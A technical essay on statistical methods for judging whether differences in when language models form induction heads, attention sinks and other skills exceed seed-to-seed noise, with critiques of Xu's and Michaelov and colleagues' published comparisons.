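Suppose four runs of A show an event at 2B, 3B, 4B and 6B tokens. Two runs of B show it at 7B and 9B, and two never do. A has 4 events, compared with an expected 1.46, and the variances add up to 0.88, so z is 2.7. A bell curve would give a p-value of 0.007. But as *Delayed treatment effects, treatment switching and heterogeneous patient populations* states, z approaches a bell curve only as samples get large. An exact permutation test gives 2 in 70, or 0.029, because all four of A's runs show the event before any of B's. With so few seeds, the permutation result is the one to report.

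This version assumes that the researcher knows the order of the events, which may be unclear when their intervals overlap. Fay and Shaw's *Exact and Asymptotic Weighted Logrank Tests for Interval Censored Data* reviews versions for events that fall between two observations. Their R package, interval, implements many of these, and a companion package, perm, performs exact permutation tests.

If only one checkpoint per run is public, a researcher knows only whether the event had happened by that checkpoint. Statisticians call this current status data. *A score test for comparing cross-sectional survival data* deals with such data when some patients will never have the event, much as some runs never learn a skill.

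A log-rank test combines differences in when runs succeed with differences in how often they succeed, so it helps to separate them. If half of A's runs succeed early and the rest never succeed, while all of B's succeed late, the two differences can cancel out. Comparing the success rates directly takes many seeds. In Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two proportions in small samples, ten successes out of ten against six out of ten gives a p-value of 0.09, and ten out of ten against five out of ten gives 0.03.

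### Several milestones at once

A comparison of two families often covers several events, such as the appearance of a previous-token head, an induction head and three skills. If both families use the same recipe and the five tests are independent, the chance that at least one difference exceeds its 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. *Beyond Bonferroni* uses it as the reference method for multiple log-rank tests, testing each of q comparisons at level α/q. With five milestones, each test has to pass at the 1% level, which raises the threshold for two single runs from 3.2s to 4.6s. The required ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.6 for a seed spread of 0.1, and from 2.6 to 4.0 for a spread of 0.3.

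The correction remains valid when the milestones are related, but it is then stricter than necessary. The milestones probably are related if a run that learns one thing early also learns others early. A main milestone chosen in advance needs no correction, and the others can serve as descriptive evidence.

Comparing two whole trajectories creates the same problem, with one test per checkpoint. Colas and colleagues propose fixing a rule before any testing, for example that more than 50 of the last 100 checkpoints must differ significantly. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each test then uses a level of

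α × (required number of significant tests) / (total number of tests),

which is 2.5% in this example. The rule is useful for lasting differences in score, but it could miss a brief difference in timing.

Making many comparisons with few seeds makes false positives especially likely. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, tested eleven ways of varying the width of the feed-forward layers (the layers between the attention layers) through a network. They compared each with a uniform width, using three paired seeds, and drew intervals extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average differences. With three pairs, such an interval contains the true average difference only 81% of the time. Even if none of the eleven designs had any effect, about two of the intervals would exclude zero on average. Mudarisov and colleagues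 rightly call these intervals exploratory and don't use them for formal tests.

### Resampling seeds and test items together

The thresholds so far treat the test items as fixed. To conclude that two recipes would also differ on other sentences or prompts, a researcher has to allow for the choice of items as well as the seeds. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues does both:

1. Draw runs at random with replacement from each recipe, as many as the recipe has.
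2. Draw test items at random with replacement, using the same items for every run.
3. Score the drawn runs on the drawn items and calculate the difference between the recipes' averages.
4. Repeat about a thousand times. The range of the differences shows how uncertain the original difference is.

If each run has several probes or fine-tuned versions, the method averages their results within the run. If runs from two recipes share a seed or starting checkpoint, it draws those runs as pairs, which preserves any correlation between their results. For unrelated families, it draws each recipe's runs separately.

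One of their experiments shows why both sources matter. They trained BERT models on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns to weaken the link between gender and occupation. One group of 25 models trained on this text throughout, and another group of 25 trained on it only in a short extra stage at the end. They then measured the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's bias for an occupation and that occupation's real gender balance. The correlation was 0.192 for full training and 0.256 for the short stage.

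| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

The combined analysis shows that full training may not reduce bias further for other occupations and seeds. Redrawing only the seeds would have made the evidence for a further reduction look strong. These p-values include only differences in the opposite direction, so a result needs a p-value below 0.025 to match the 5% level used for the thresholds here.

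Pairing made a large difference in another comparison from the same study. The bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds before the extra stage, and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. These ranges overlap, but each later model was a continuation of an original one. Comparing each model with its earlier version gave an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

To apply the method to emergence times, a researcher would recalculate each drawn run's trajectory on the drawn items, date the event again and average the logarithms of the new times. The proof covers measures that are simple averages over test items. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work more widely, but an emergence time is the point where a curve crosses a threshold, so the method is worth checking on simulated trajectories first.

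Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 seeds, because so few runs represent the full range of possible runs poorly. With ten runs per recipe, a simple bootstrap of the seeds gives about 8% false positives instead of 5%, and with 25, as in the MultiBERTs, it gives about 6%. A cautious approach with ten seeds is to require both the t-based threshold and the Multi-Bootstrap to support the difference.

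If one family has a single run, Sellam and colleagues suggest treating it as a fixed baseline and checking where it falls relative to the other recipe's confidence interval. They warn that this provides no information about the baseline's own variance, which matters a great deal for claims about recipes. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends only 0.72s in each direction, and a new run of the same recipe would fall outside it about half the time. To support a claim about recipes, the single run has to pass the 2.4s threshold.

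### How large a true difference a test can detect

A test at the 5% level limits false positives, but it may still miss real differences. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

| Comparison | True difference detected 80% of the time | As a ratio, spread 0.1 | As a ratio, spread 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single runs, s from ten other runs | 4.5σ | 1.6 | 3.8 |
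| One run against ten | 3.3σ | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Three against three | 3.1σ | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Six against six | 1.8σ | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Ten against ten | 1.3σ | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These values are larger than the thresholds because a true difference exactly at the threshold would be detected only about half the time. They agree well with simulations by Colas and colleagues, in which five runs per group detected a difference of two standard deviations 79% of the time and three runs detected it 47% of the time.

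Adding runs to only one recipe soon stops helping. Rittmo and McIntosh explain that more controls describe the control group better but do not reduce the variation of the single case. If the true difference is 2σ, comparing one run of B with ten runs of A has about a 40% chance of detecting it. The chance rises to 47% with 25 runs of A and never exceeds 52%, however many runs of A are added. With three more runs of B and still only ten of A, it rises to about 87%.

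A pilot study can underestimate how many seeds are needed. Colas and colleagues give an example in which the calculation yields 17 seeds per group with the correct spread, but only 7 with an underestimate that five pilot runs could easily produce. They recommend doing at least 20 pilot runs, which is rarely affordable in pre-training, and using more seeds than the calculation yields.

### Showing that two families match

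A difference below the threshold doesn't show that two families have the same timing. The test may have had too little power, as it usually does with only one run per family. Showing that two families match requires an equivalence test, which starts by setting the largest difference that would be too small to matter.

The researcher chooses this margin M before looking at the dates, for example ln(1.5) if a factor of 1.5 would make no practical difference. The two recipes count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −M and M:

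|difference| + t₉₀ × s × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B) < M.

Here t₉₀ is the value that Student's t distribution exceeds, in either direction, 10% of the time. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One rules out that A is later by more than M, and the other rules out that A is earlier by more than M.

Even identical dates can't establish equivalence if the margin is too narrow for the number of runs. The smallest usable margins are as follows.

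| Comparison | Smallest margin | As a ratio, s = 0.1 | As a ratio, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single runs, s from ten other runs | 2.6s | 1.30 | 2.18 |
| One run against ten | 1.9s | 1.21 | 1.78 |
| Three against three | 1.7s | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| Six against six | 1.05s | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| Ten against ten | 0.78s | 1.08 | 1.26 |

With a spread of 0.3 and a margin of 1.5, two single runs could not show a match even if their dates were identical. Ten runs of each recipe could, if their average dates differed by a factor of less than 1.19. With a spread of 0.1, two single runs would be enough if their dates differed by a factor of less than about 1.16 and the grid could resolve a difference that small. When dates are intervals, the least favourable ends are now the ones farthest apart. Two families whose events both fall between steps 1,000 and 2,000 could differ by nearly a factor of two,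 so the grid alone makes it impossible to show a match within a margin of 1.5.

Two recipes can also differ significantly and still be equivalent. With ten runs each and a spread of 0.05, a ratio of 1.10 exceeds the threshold of 1.05 but lies well within a margin of 1.5. The recipes' timing would then differ by an amount the researcher had already decided was too small to matter.

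## Testing two published cross-family comparisons

Break-even spreads are most useful for published comparisons, since nobody is likely to train more models for them. Xu measures when attention heads emerge in training, using one run of each of three models that use about 1B weights per token. Michaelov and colleagues compare much smaller models of three architectures, with six runs per architecture.

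### How Xu screened the heads

Xu compares Pythia 1B, the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B, and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024). Each layer contains 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token, so the model uses 1.3B of its 6.9B weights per token.

At each checkpoint, Xu gave the model 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 random tokens. Each sequence contains a token A followed by a token B, then more filler, and ends with A again. From the final A, an induction head should attend to B, a previous-token head to the token just before that A, and an attention sink to the first token in the sequence. Xu scores each pattern by its selectivity, which is the attention a head gives to the target divided by what the target would get if attention were spread evenly. A head counts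 as an induction head if its selectivity for that pattern is 50 or more. It counts as a sink if its selectivity for the sink pattern is 30 or more and no other pattern scores higher.

A head can meet these thresholds and count as a sink even when most of its attention goes to other tokens. With one target among 256 tokens, a selectivity of 50 means the target receives about 20% of the head's attention, and 30 means it receives about 12%. A longer test sequence would lower these percentages further, because an even spread would give each token less attention.

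Xu also can't have used the published formula exactly as written, because its maximum is 255 and Xu reports a sink at 585. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper on the same method, reports a previous-token head at 27,776. The denominator was presumably the attention that the head actually gave to other positions. For applying the method to another family, Xu's code is therefore a safer source for the calculation than the formula.

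The same threshold may also select different things in different models. In the companion paper, Xu disabled the heads above various thresholds to see which ones the finished models needed for induction. The best threshold was between 10 and 30 for Pythia, between 30 and 50 for OLMoE, and at least 100 for OLMo. Xu still used 50 for all three, which captured at least 94% of the effect in each model.

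### The checkpoints behind the dates

Xu describes the study as 30 measurements, ten checkpoints for each model, but the table lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. The listed checkpoints run from 2.1M to 300B tokens for Pythia, from 2B to 3,048B for OLMo, and from 20B to 5,117B for OLMoE.

Xu dates each milestone to the first checkpoint that meets it. Pythia has at least three induction heads by about 6B tokens, OLMo by 23B and OLMoE by 20B. Half of all heads are sinks by 300B tokens in Pythia, 264B in OLMo and 419B in OLMoE. Xu's two main conclusions about timing are that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in OLMo and OLMoE, and that sinks appear abruptly in OLMo but gradually in the other two models.

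The table below replaces each date with an interval, in billions of tokens, from the last listed checkpoint that fails to the first that passes. The last two columns compare OLMo with Pythia, using the least favourable ends of the intervals and the multiplier of 3.2 for two single runs.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B | Smallest ratio, OLMo to Pythia | Break-even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
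| At least 3 induction heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 10 to 23 | 20 or earlier | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| At least 30 heads that attend to the current token | 1.1 to 6.3 | 23 to 52 | 20 or earlier | 3.7 | 0.40 |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 52 to 117 | 20 or earlier | 8.3 | 0.66 |
| Sinks in 10% of heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 117 to 264 | 20 to 41 | 18.6 | 0.91 |
| Sinks in 50% of heads | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 | Intervals overlap | None |

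Many of these intervals are wider than they need to be. Xu writes that the sampled checkpoints are the published ones, but Pythia also has checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, which fall inside its first interval. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), there is a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, which would put five more checkpoints inside OLMo's interval for induction heads and 69 inside its interval for sinks. Muennighoff and colleagues released OLMoE checkpoints every 5,000 steps, 244 in all.

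### Induction heads: a small gap that may be real

For induction heads, the smallest possible gap between Pythia and OLMo is 10B divided by 6.3B, a factor of 1.6. Both models train on about 2.1M tokens per step, so step counts avoid the rounding and give 5,000/3,000, a factor of 1.67 with a break-even spread of 0.16. (The loading example on OLMo's model card puts step 1,000 at 4B tokens, but a run of 1,454,000 steps and 3,048B tokens must have used about 2.1M per step.)

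The best estimate of the seed spread for induction heads in small models is about 0.10, so the gap would exceed seed noise if the spread is as small in 1B models. However, the margin is thin. The confidence interval for that estimate extends to 0.16, and correcting for tests at the five milestones in the table raises the multiplier from 3.2 to 4.6. This lowers the break-even spread to 0.10, the same as the estimate.

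Xu's milestone is also less stable than the events behind that estimate. The small-model studies dated the formation of induction in general, whereas Xu's date depends on when a third head passes the selectivity threshold. OLMo has only three induction heads at the end of training, and one has a selectivity of 56, just above the threshold. A run with another seed might well end with two and never reach the milestone, or have a third head that passes much earlier.

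Xu's figures for OLMo are also hard to reconcile. The milestones table lists three induction heads at 23B tokens, but another table puts the first checkpoint with all three final heads at 3,048B. Both can be true if a head that qualified at 23B later stopped qualifying. The date of "the third induction head" would then depend on whether the phrase means the third head to qualify or the last of the final three, and the two dates differ by a factor of more than 100.

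Other measurements make a real difference more likely. While checking the noise in the selectivity scores, Xu found a Pythia head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1B tokens. Howe places induction between 1.07B and 2.1B tokens in Pythia and between 8B and 12B in a first-generation OLMo. If he applied the same criterion to both families, the ratio is at least 3.8. The break-even spread at that ratio is 0.42, about four times the estimate from small models. His Pythia models include sizes other than 1B, but Aoyama and colleagues found in their experiments that size did not significantly affect when induction heads formed.

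Batch size and context length probably don't explain OLMo's delay either. According to AI2's model card, OLMo has a context length of 4,096 tokens, so a batch of 2.1M tokens contains about 512 sequences. Pythia has half the context length and twice as many sequences per batch. The equation of Aoyama and colleagues then predicts that OLMo should form induction heads after about 16% fewer tokens than Pythia. This difference is smaller than the equation's typical error, so the prediction is best read as giving no reason to expect a delay.

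Measuring the seven skipped checkpoints would help more than further argument. If Pythia has three induction heads at step 2,000 and OLMo still has fewer than three at step 10,000, the smallest ratio rises to 5 and the break-even spread rises to 0.50.

The data can't show whether OLMoE forms induction heads earlier or later than Pythia or OLMo. OLMoE already has at least five induction heads at its first checkpoint, at 20B tokens, so they could have formed at any point before then. That interval contains all of Pythia's and overlaps with OLMo's.

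### Attention sinks: a large gap at 10% and none at 50%

The gap is much larger for the 10% milestone. By 6.3B tokens, 10.9% of Pythia's heads are sinks, while only 7.4% of OLMo's are at 117B. OLMo therefore needs at least 18 times as many tokens to reach the milestone. The break-even spread is 0.91, so for seed noise to explain this gap, a typical run would have to reach the milestone about 2.5 times earlier or later than the centre.

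Nobody appears to have published the seed spread for sink formation in 1B-parameter models, so this comparison has no direct baseline. But its break-even spread of 0.91 is far above the rough upper bounds of 0.32 and 0.37 for other early attention patterns in small Pythia models, so the OLMo and Pythia recipes very probably differ in when sinks begin to spread. OLMoE falls between them. Its smallest ratio to Pythia is 3.2, with a break-even spread of 0.36, and OLMo's smallest ratio to OLMoE is 2.9, with a break-even spread of 0.33. These two gaps are less secure because their break-even spreads are close to the upper bounds.

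At 50%, however, OLMo's interval of 117B to 264B lies entirely inside both Pythia's and OLMoE's, so any of the three models could have been first, even if there were no variation between seeds.

OLMo is the last of the three to have sinks in 10% of its heads but the first to have them in 70%. It reaches 70% by 264B tokens, whereas OLMoE reaches it between 838B and 1,677B tokens and Pythia does not reach it within its 300B tokens of training. The claim that sinks form later in OLMo is therefore true only of their first appearance.

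Some of these dates also depend on a single head. Xu's counts for each layer show that Pythia had 38 sinks among its 128 heads at 21B tokens, or 29.7%. Xu therefore dates the 30% milestone to 80B, but one more sink would have moved it to 21B. OLMoE missed the 70% milestone by one head at 838B, which doubled the date to 1,677B.

Of these three runs, OLMo had the steepest rise in its share of sinks, and checkpoint spacing does not explain the difference. OLMo's share rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between 117B and 264B tokens, an average of about 54 percentage points per doubling of training tokens. Pythia's steepest stretch averaged about 11 points per doubling, and no stretch in OLMoE can have averaged more than about 26. More checkpoints could reveal a steeper stretch within OLMo's rise, but they could not lower its average. Whether another OLMo seed would rise as steeply is unknown.

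### Claims about order within one run

Xu's claim that induction heads form before sinks compares events within a run, so establishing it for that run doesn't require other seeds. However, the timing of each event is known only to within a checkpoint interval. Xu divides the token count at which sinks form by the count at which induction heads form, which gives 264B/23B = 11.5 for OLMo and 419B/20B = 21 for OLMoE. If sinks formed as early and induction heads as late as the intervals allow, the ratios would be 117/23 and 104/20, so the ratio is certain to be at least five in each model, but not ten.

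Xu presents this separation as a feature of OLMo and OLMoE, but the same calculation gives at least 80/6.3, or about 13, for Pythia. Xu is more cautious about Pythia because its induction heads and first 10% of sinks appear between the same two checkpoints. Measured at the 10% threshold, OLMoE's separation is also uncertain, because its induction heads had formed by 20B and its sinks passed 10% after 20B, possibly straight after. Only OLMo clearly has a long delay before sinks start to spread.

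Xu also proposes that a rise in participation ratio is an early sign that a head is about to specialise. The ratio estimates how many independent directions the head's output covers across the 2,000 test sequences. In Pythia's strongest induction head, it rose from 2.6 at 0.13B tokens to 27 at 0.54B, while selectivity was first measured above 50 at 6.3B. Xu describes this as a lead of about a factor of 12. But selectivity is known to be below 50 only up to 1.07B tokens, so the lead could be as small as a factor of two.

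Xu also finds no sinks in the first two layers at any sampled checkpoint of any model. Since the three recipes agree, there is no gap to compare with seed spread, and the remaining uncertainty is how often an exception might occur. If 60% of runs had an exception, three runs would all lack one about 6% of the time. Xu cites the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, which supports the finding, but a handful of runs is too few to justify calling the absence of these sinks "an architectural property".

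### Earliest in tokens, latest as a share of training

Xu's account of the very first sinks shows how the choice of clock can reverse a conclusion.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with a sink, according to Xu's text | 6.3B tokens | 10B tokens | 20B tokens |
| As a share of the run | 2.1% | 0.33% | 0.39% |

By these dates, Pythia's sinks appear earliest in tokens but latest as a share of training. The order reverses because OLMo trained on ten times as much text as Pythia, and OLMoE on seventeen times as much. Xu nevertheless writes that sinks appear at a later "absolute token count" in Pythia, when they appear later only as a share of training. Even in tokens, Pythia's lead over OLMoE is uncertain because OLMoE has no checkpoint before 20B tokens.

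The date for OLMo's first sink also conflicts with Xu's tables. The text puts it in layer 4 at 10B tokens, but the tables show no sinks at 23B or 52B and the first 19 at 117B. The head can't have stopped being a sink in between, because Xu reports that no sink in any model ever did. The text may use a lower threshold than the tables. If the tables are right, OLMo's first sinks appeared between 52B and 117B tokens, after 1.7% to 3.8% of its training. That would be later than Pythia's in tokens, and possibly also as a share of training.

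### The recipes differ in more than Xu allows

Xu says that OLMo and OLMoE both trained on DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages, and so treats the comparison between them as a test of architecture. But AI2 reports that OLMo 1B July 2024 trained on version 1.7 of its own Dolma collection. DCLM's web pages do make up about 95% of OLMoE's corpus, by the token counts of Muennighoff and colleagues, and the rest is code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

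OLMo and OLMoE therefore differ in corpus as well as architecture, so Xu's conclusion that "the same data delivers two different formation curves" doesn't hold. Muennighoff and colleagues state that OLMoE differs from the OLMo models in architecture, several training settings and dataset. OLMoE uses QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that an attention head compares. That could plausibly affect sinks more directly than the experts do.

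Changes that appear only at the last checkpoint, such as OLMo's third final induction head, may be effects of annealing, a closing stage in which the learning rate falls to zero, rather than of long training. According to AI2's model card, *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024), the final OLMoE model comes from step 1,200,000 followed by 100B tokens of annealing. Xu's last OLMoE checkpoint, at step 1,223,842, is that annealed model. OLMo's card describes a similar stage on a higher-quality part of Dolma.

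The gap in early sinks between Pythia and OLMo still remains, and it is a difference between two training recipes, however their corpora are labeled. Xu acknowledges that each model has only one seed and that the findings describe "what these specific runs produced", but the paper's general conclusions about how data and architecture shape sink formation go well beyond those runs.

### Induction heads change within a run

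Xu's most useful result for comparing circuits is that, within a single run, the heads that first pass the induction screen are mostly not the ones that pass it at the end. Xu measures this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap is 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE, and it stays between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

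Pythia's overlap figure is consistent with five induction heads at 6.3B tokens and three at the end, with two heads in both sets, so two of the six distinct heads are shared. OLMoE's is consistent with five heads at 20B tokens and four at the end, again with two in both, so two of the seven distinct heads are shared. OLMo kept all its original induction heads and gained more.

Some of these heads crossed the threshold by a wide margin. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20B tokens had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. One of Pythia's final induction heads was not yet an induction head at 6.3B tokens and ended with a selectivity of 113.

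To test whether the departing heads still mattered, Xu disabled them and measured the models' accuracy on the artificial sequences. Disabling Pythia's departing heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the heads first formed but did not lower it at the end, when they had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, disabling its departing heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at first and still lowered it by 4.0 at the end. Two of those heads had switched to attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token, a step that induction also needs. The screen misses heads like these because it detects only attention to the token that follows the earlier occurrence.

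The final accuracies are only about 4% to 5% for Pythia and OLMoE, so a loss of three or four points removes most of the accuracy. Xu compared each effect with those of four to eight random sets of heads from the same layers and reported the difference in standard deviations. With so few controls, the test for comparing one case with a small group is more appropriate. Disabling Pythia's final induction heads had an effect 2.9 standard deviations from the controls, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the p-value is about 0.08 with four controls or 0.03 with eight. The effect of 5.6 standard deviations for one OLMoE head is significant at the 5% level with either four or eight controls.

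This turnover limits what a comparison of circuits between families can show. If two checkpoints of one run share only a third of their induction heads, which heads perform induction in that family depends on the checkpoint. A comparison between families should therefore use equally trained models and name the checkpoints. Researchers studying timing should also decide in advance whether to measure when the first heads start performing a function or when the heads that perform it at the end of training start doing so.

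Besides turnover, heads also differ between seeds. In the companion paper, Xu trained a 51M model with six seeds on children's stories mixed with a task that requires recalling a code word. All six runs learned the task, but with different heads. The method identified four heads in the first of eight layers under one seed, and only heads in the last three layers under the other five. In the three 1B models, whose layers are numbered 0 to 15, the final induction heads are in layers 4 and 7 of Pythia, layers 2, 4 and 12 of OLMo, and layers 5, 7, 9 and 12 of OLMoE. Given how far the location moved between seeds of one small model, these differences are not evidence that the families differ.

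In one claim in the companion paper, Xu overlooks that head numbers are arbitrary. When Xu disabled four first-layer heads in a second seed, using the numbers of the four important heads in the first, accuracy fell from 53% to 25%. Xu concludes that both seeds use the same heads. A simpler explanation is that the second seed relies on its first layer in general, and disabling any four heads there might have had a similar effect. The published control for that seed disabled random heads only in the last two layers, so it can't rule this out.

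### Six seeds of three architectures

Michaelov and colleagues can separate differences between recipes from differences between seeds because their Parc suite has six seeds each of a Pythia, a Mamba and an RWKV model. They also studied the PolyPythias, the larger Pythia models and the Mistral project's GPT-2 models.

They took 77,999 words in sentences that none of the models had seen in training and recorded the log-probability each model gave each word at each checkpoint. They then fitted a regression that predicts this log-probability from three quantities: how common the word is, how likely it is given the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the context. The weights on the first two show how closely the model's predictions follow word frequency and short word sequences.

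| Phase | Weight of word frequency | Weight of the preceding four words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply to a peak | Flat or slightly negative |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply |
| 3 | Settles | Settles |

All the models went through the phases in this order, from 14M to 12B parameters and across both corpora. When the weight of word frequency peaked, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. After the earliest steps, they never explained less than half. Results varied so little between seeds that the confidence intervals are mostly invisible in the plots.

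The timing of the phases was less uniform. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but in GPT-2 the smaller of the two sizes was earlier, so a trend with size in one family may not hold in another. The models trained on OpenWebText also tended to enter the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models trained on the Pile. Each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens, so they tended to reach the phases after less than a quarter as many tokens. The two groups also differ in batch size, context length and other settings, so the difference in timing can't be attributed to the corpus alone.

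The outlying checkpoint at step 256,000 of one 345M GPT-2 run also distorts the spread, and by itself widens the confidence interval for that size near the end of training. If three of four runs agree and the fourth differs by some amount, the standard deviation is half that amount. Michaelov and colleagues examined this run at steps 128,000, 256,000 and 400,000, but the suite has many checkpoints in between. Measuring the checkpoints next to step 256,000 would show whether the problem lasted or affected only one saved file.

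### Why a correlation of 0.93 says little about timing

From step 80 (about 42M tokens) onwards, the log-probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether the models differed in architecture or only in seed. These correlations are good evidence that the models make similar predictions but, like Trott's correlations between trajectories, they do not rule out large differences in timing.

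Suppose a model's log-probabilities shift gradually from word frequency to prediction from the preceding four words. Let these two quantities have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.7 with each other. If one model is 20% of the way through the shift and another is 60% of the way, their log-probabilities still have a correlation of 0.95. If the whole shift takes a tenfold increase in training and proceeds evenly on the log scale, the second model is ahead by a factor of 2.5. (These values are invented, but nothing in them is extreme.)

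A minimum over all pairs also leaves out the baseline, so it can't show whether two architectures agree less with each other than two seeds of one architecture do. Parc also allows a check on the effect of data order. Its Pythia and Mamba runs form 36 cross-architecture pairs, six of which share a seed. If those six agree more than the other 30, the extra agreement comes from the order of the data, because a shared seed can't give two different architectures the same weights.

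### Pairing the runs by seed

The shared sequences are most useful for comparing when events happen in training. Michaelov and colleagues did not publish emergence times, but a researcher could find the step at which an event occurs in every run, such as the peak in the weight of word frequency, and then compare the architectures within each seed. The invented step numbers below show why this helps.

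| Seed | Pythia | Mamba | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 170 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 230 | 205 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 180 | 160 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 260 | 215 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 210 | 190 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 240 | 200 | 0.18 |

The average log ratio is 0.145, so the event comes about 16% later in Pythia. If the runs are not paired by seed, the combined seed spread is 0.124 and the threshold for six runs against six is 0.16, so the difference is too small to count. Pairing them by seed reduces the standard deviation to 0.038 and the threshold to 0.04 for six pairs, and the difference is well above that.

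The signs of the six differences provide a check that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If neither architecture tended to be earlier, all six differences would have the same sign 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. Three architectures require three comparisons, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 1.7%. Six matching signs are then no longer enough, and the threshold for the paired averages rises from 1.05 to 1.44 times the standard deviation of the differences.

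Pairing can't make up for a coarse grid of checkpoints. The published analysis used only ten of the 73 checkpoints in each Parc run, most at twice the step of the one before. On that grid, all the events in the invented example would fall between steps 160 and 320, except Mamba's under seed 2, which would be dated to step 160. The 16% difference would be impossible to measure. The remaining checkpoints are public, so using them would take only more computing time.

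Further analysis cannot remove two other limits of the design. Training ends after about 2.1B tokens, which is too early to observe most skills or any event near the end of a normal run. Michaelov and colleagues also matched each architecture's original training settings where they could, so a difference between Pythia and Mamba may come partly from those settings.

However, 2.1B tokens should be enough for induction heads to form. Parc uses batches of 512 sequences with a context of 1,024 tokens. With the same settings, the small models of Aoyama and colleagues formed induction heads after about 0.43B tokens. The six Parc-Pythia models are three times the size, but they probably formed induction heads during their runs too, and their checkpoints are more closely spaced at that stage than those of PolyPythias. Measuring when this happened in each run would give a direct estimate of seed spread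 for a 160M transformer trained on web text.

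## Getting a baseline for a family that has only one run

Michaelov and colleagues could compare differences between architectures with differences between seeds because they trained six runs of each model. Someone comparing Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B has one run of each and probably can't train ten more. The best substitute is to train new seeds but stop them soon after the event. Borrowing a spread from another size or family takes far less compute, but nobody knows how well it transfers. Measuring the fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run takes almost no compute, and it is informative about final scores but not about when events happen in training.

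### Training new seeds only as far as the event

A training run uses most of its compute after the early events. Pythia's run lasts 143,000 steps, so training a new seed to step 5,000 takes 3.5% of the compute of a full run, and ten such seeds take about a third. Five thousand steps are enough to capture the formation of many of the attention heads that researchers date, since van der Wal and colleagues note that several kinds of circuit appear in Pythia between about steps 1,000 and 5,000.

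Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Training a 1B model for 5,000 steps of 2.1M tokens each therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that training a 3B model on 21B tokens took about 1,136 hours of A100 GPU time. At the same efficiency, a 1B model with Pythia's batch size would need the following GPU time.

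| Last step | Tokens | Operations per seed | A100 hours per seed | Ten seeds, in full Pythia runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.2B | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 76 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 10.5B | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 190 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 | 42B | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 760 | 1.4 |
| 47,700 | 100B | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 1,800 | 3.3 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 5,400 | 10 |

A group with sixteen A100s could train one seed to step 5,000 in about twelve hours and ten seeds in five days.

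Dividing the new seeds between the two families is usually better than using them all on one. Ten new seeds of Pythia plus the released run give eleven runs to compare with OLMo's one, and the threshold difference is 2.3 times the seed spread. With five new seeds of each, both families have six runs, and the threshold falls to 1.3 times the spread.

Xu found three induction heads in Pythia by step 3,000, but OLMo still had fewer than three at step 5,000 and reached three by 23B tokens. Training five new Pythia seeds to 10.5B tokens and five new OLMo seeds to 23B would process about 170B tokens and take about 3,000 A100 hours. If the seed spread were 0.3, the threshold would be a ratio of 1.47 with the ten new seeds split evenly (six runs against six), but 2.0 with all ten in one family (eleven against one). The smallest ratio that Xu's checkpoints allow is 1.67 (5,000 steps to 3,000), and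 if the averages differed by that much, only the even split would detect it.

### Setting up the short runs

The short runs must keep the learning-rate schedule of the full run. Pythia's learning rate rises during a warm-up period and then falls along a cosine curve to its lowest point at step 143,000. Setting the training length to 5,000 steps normally compresses the whole schedule into those steps, so the learning rate falls far too soon. Leaving the length at 143,000 and stopping the run at step 5,000 avoids this.

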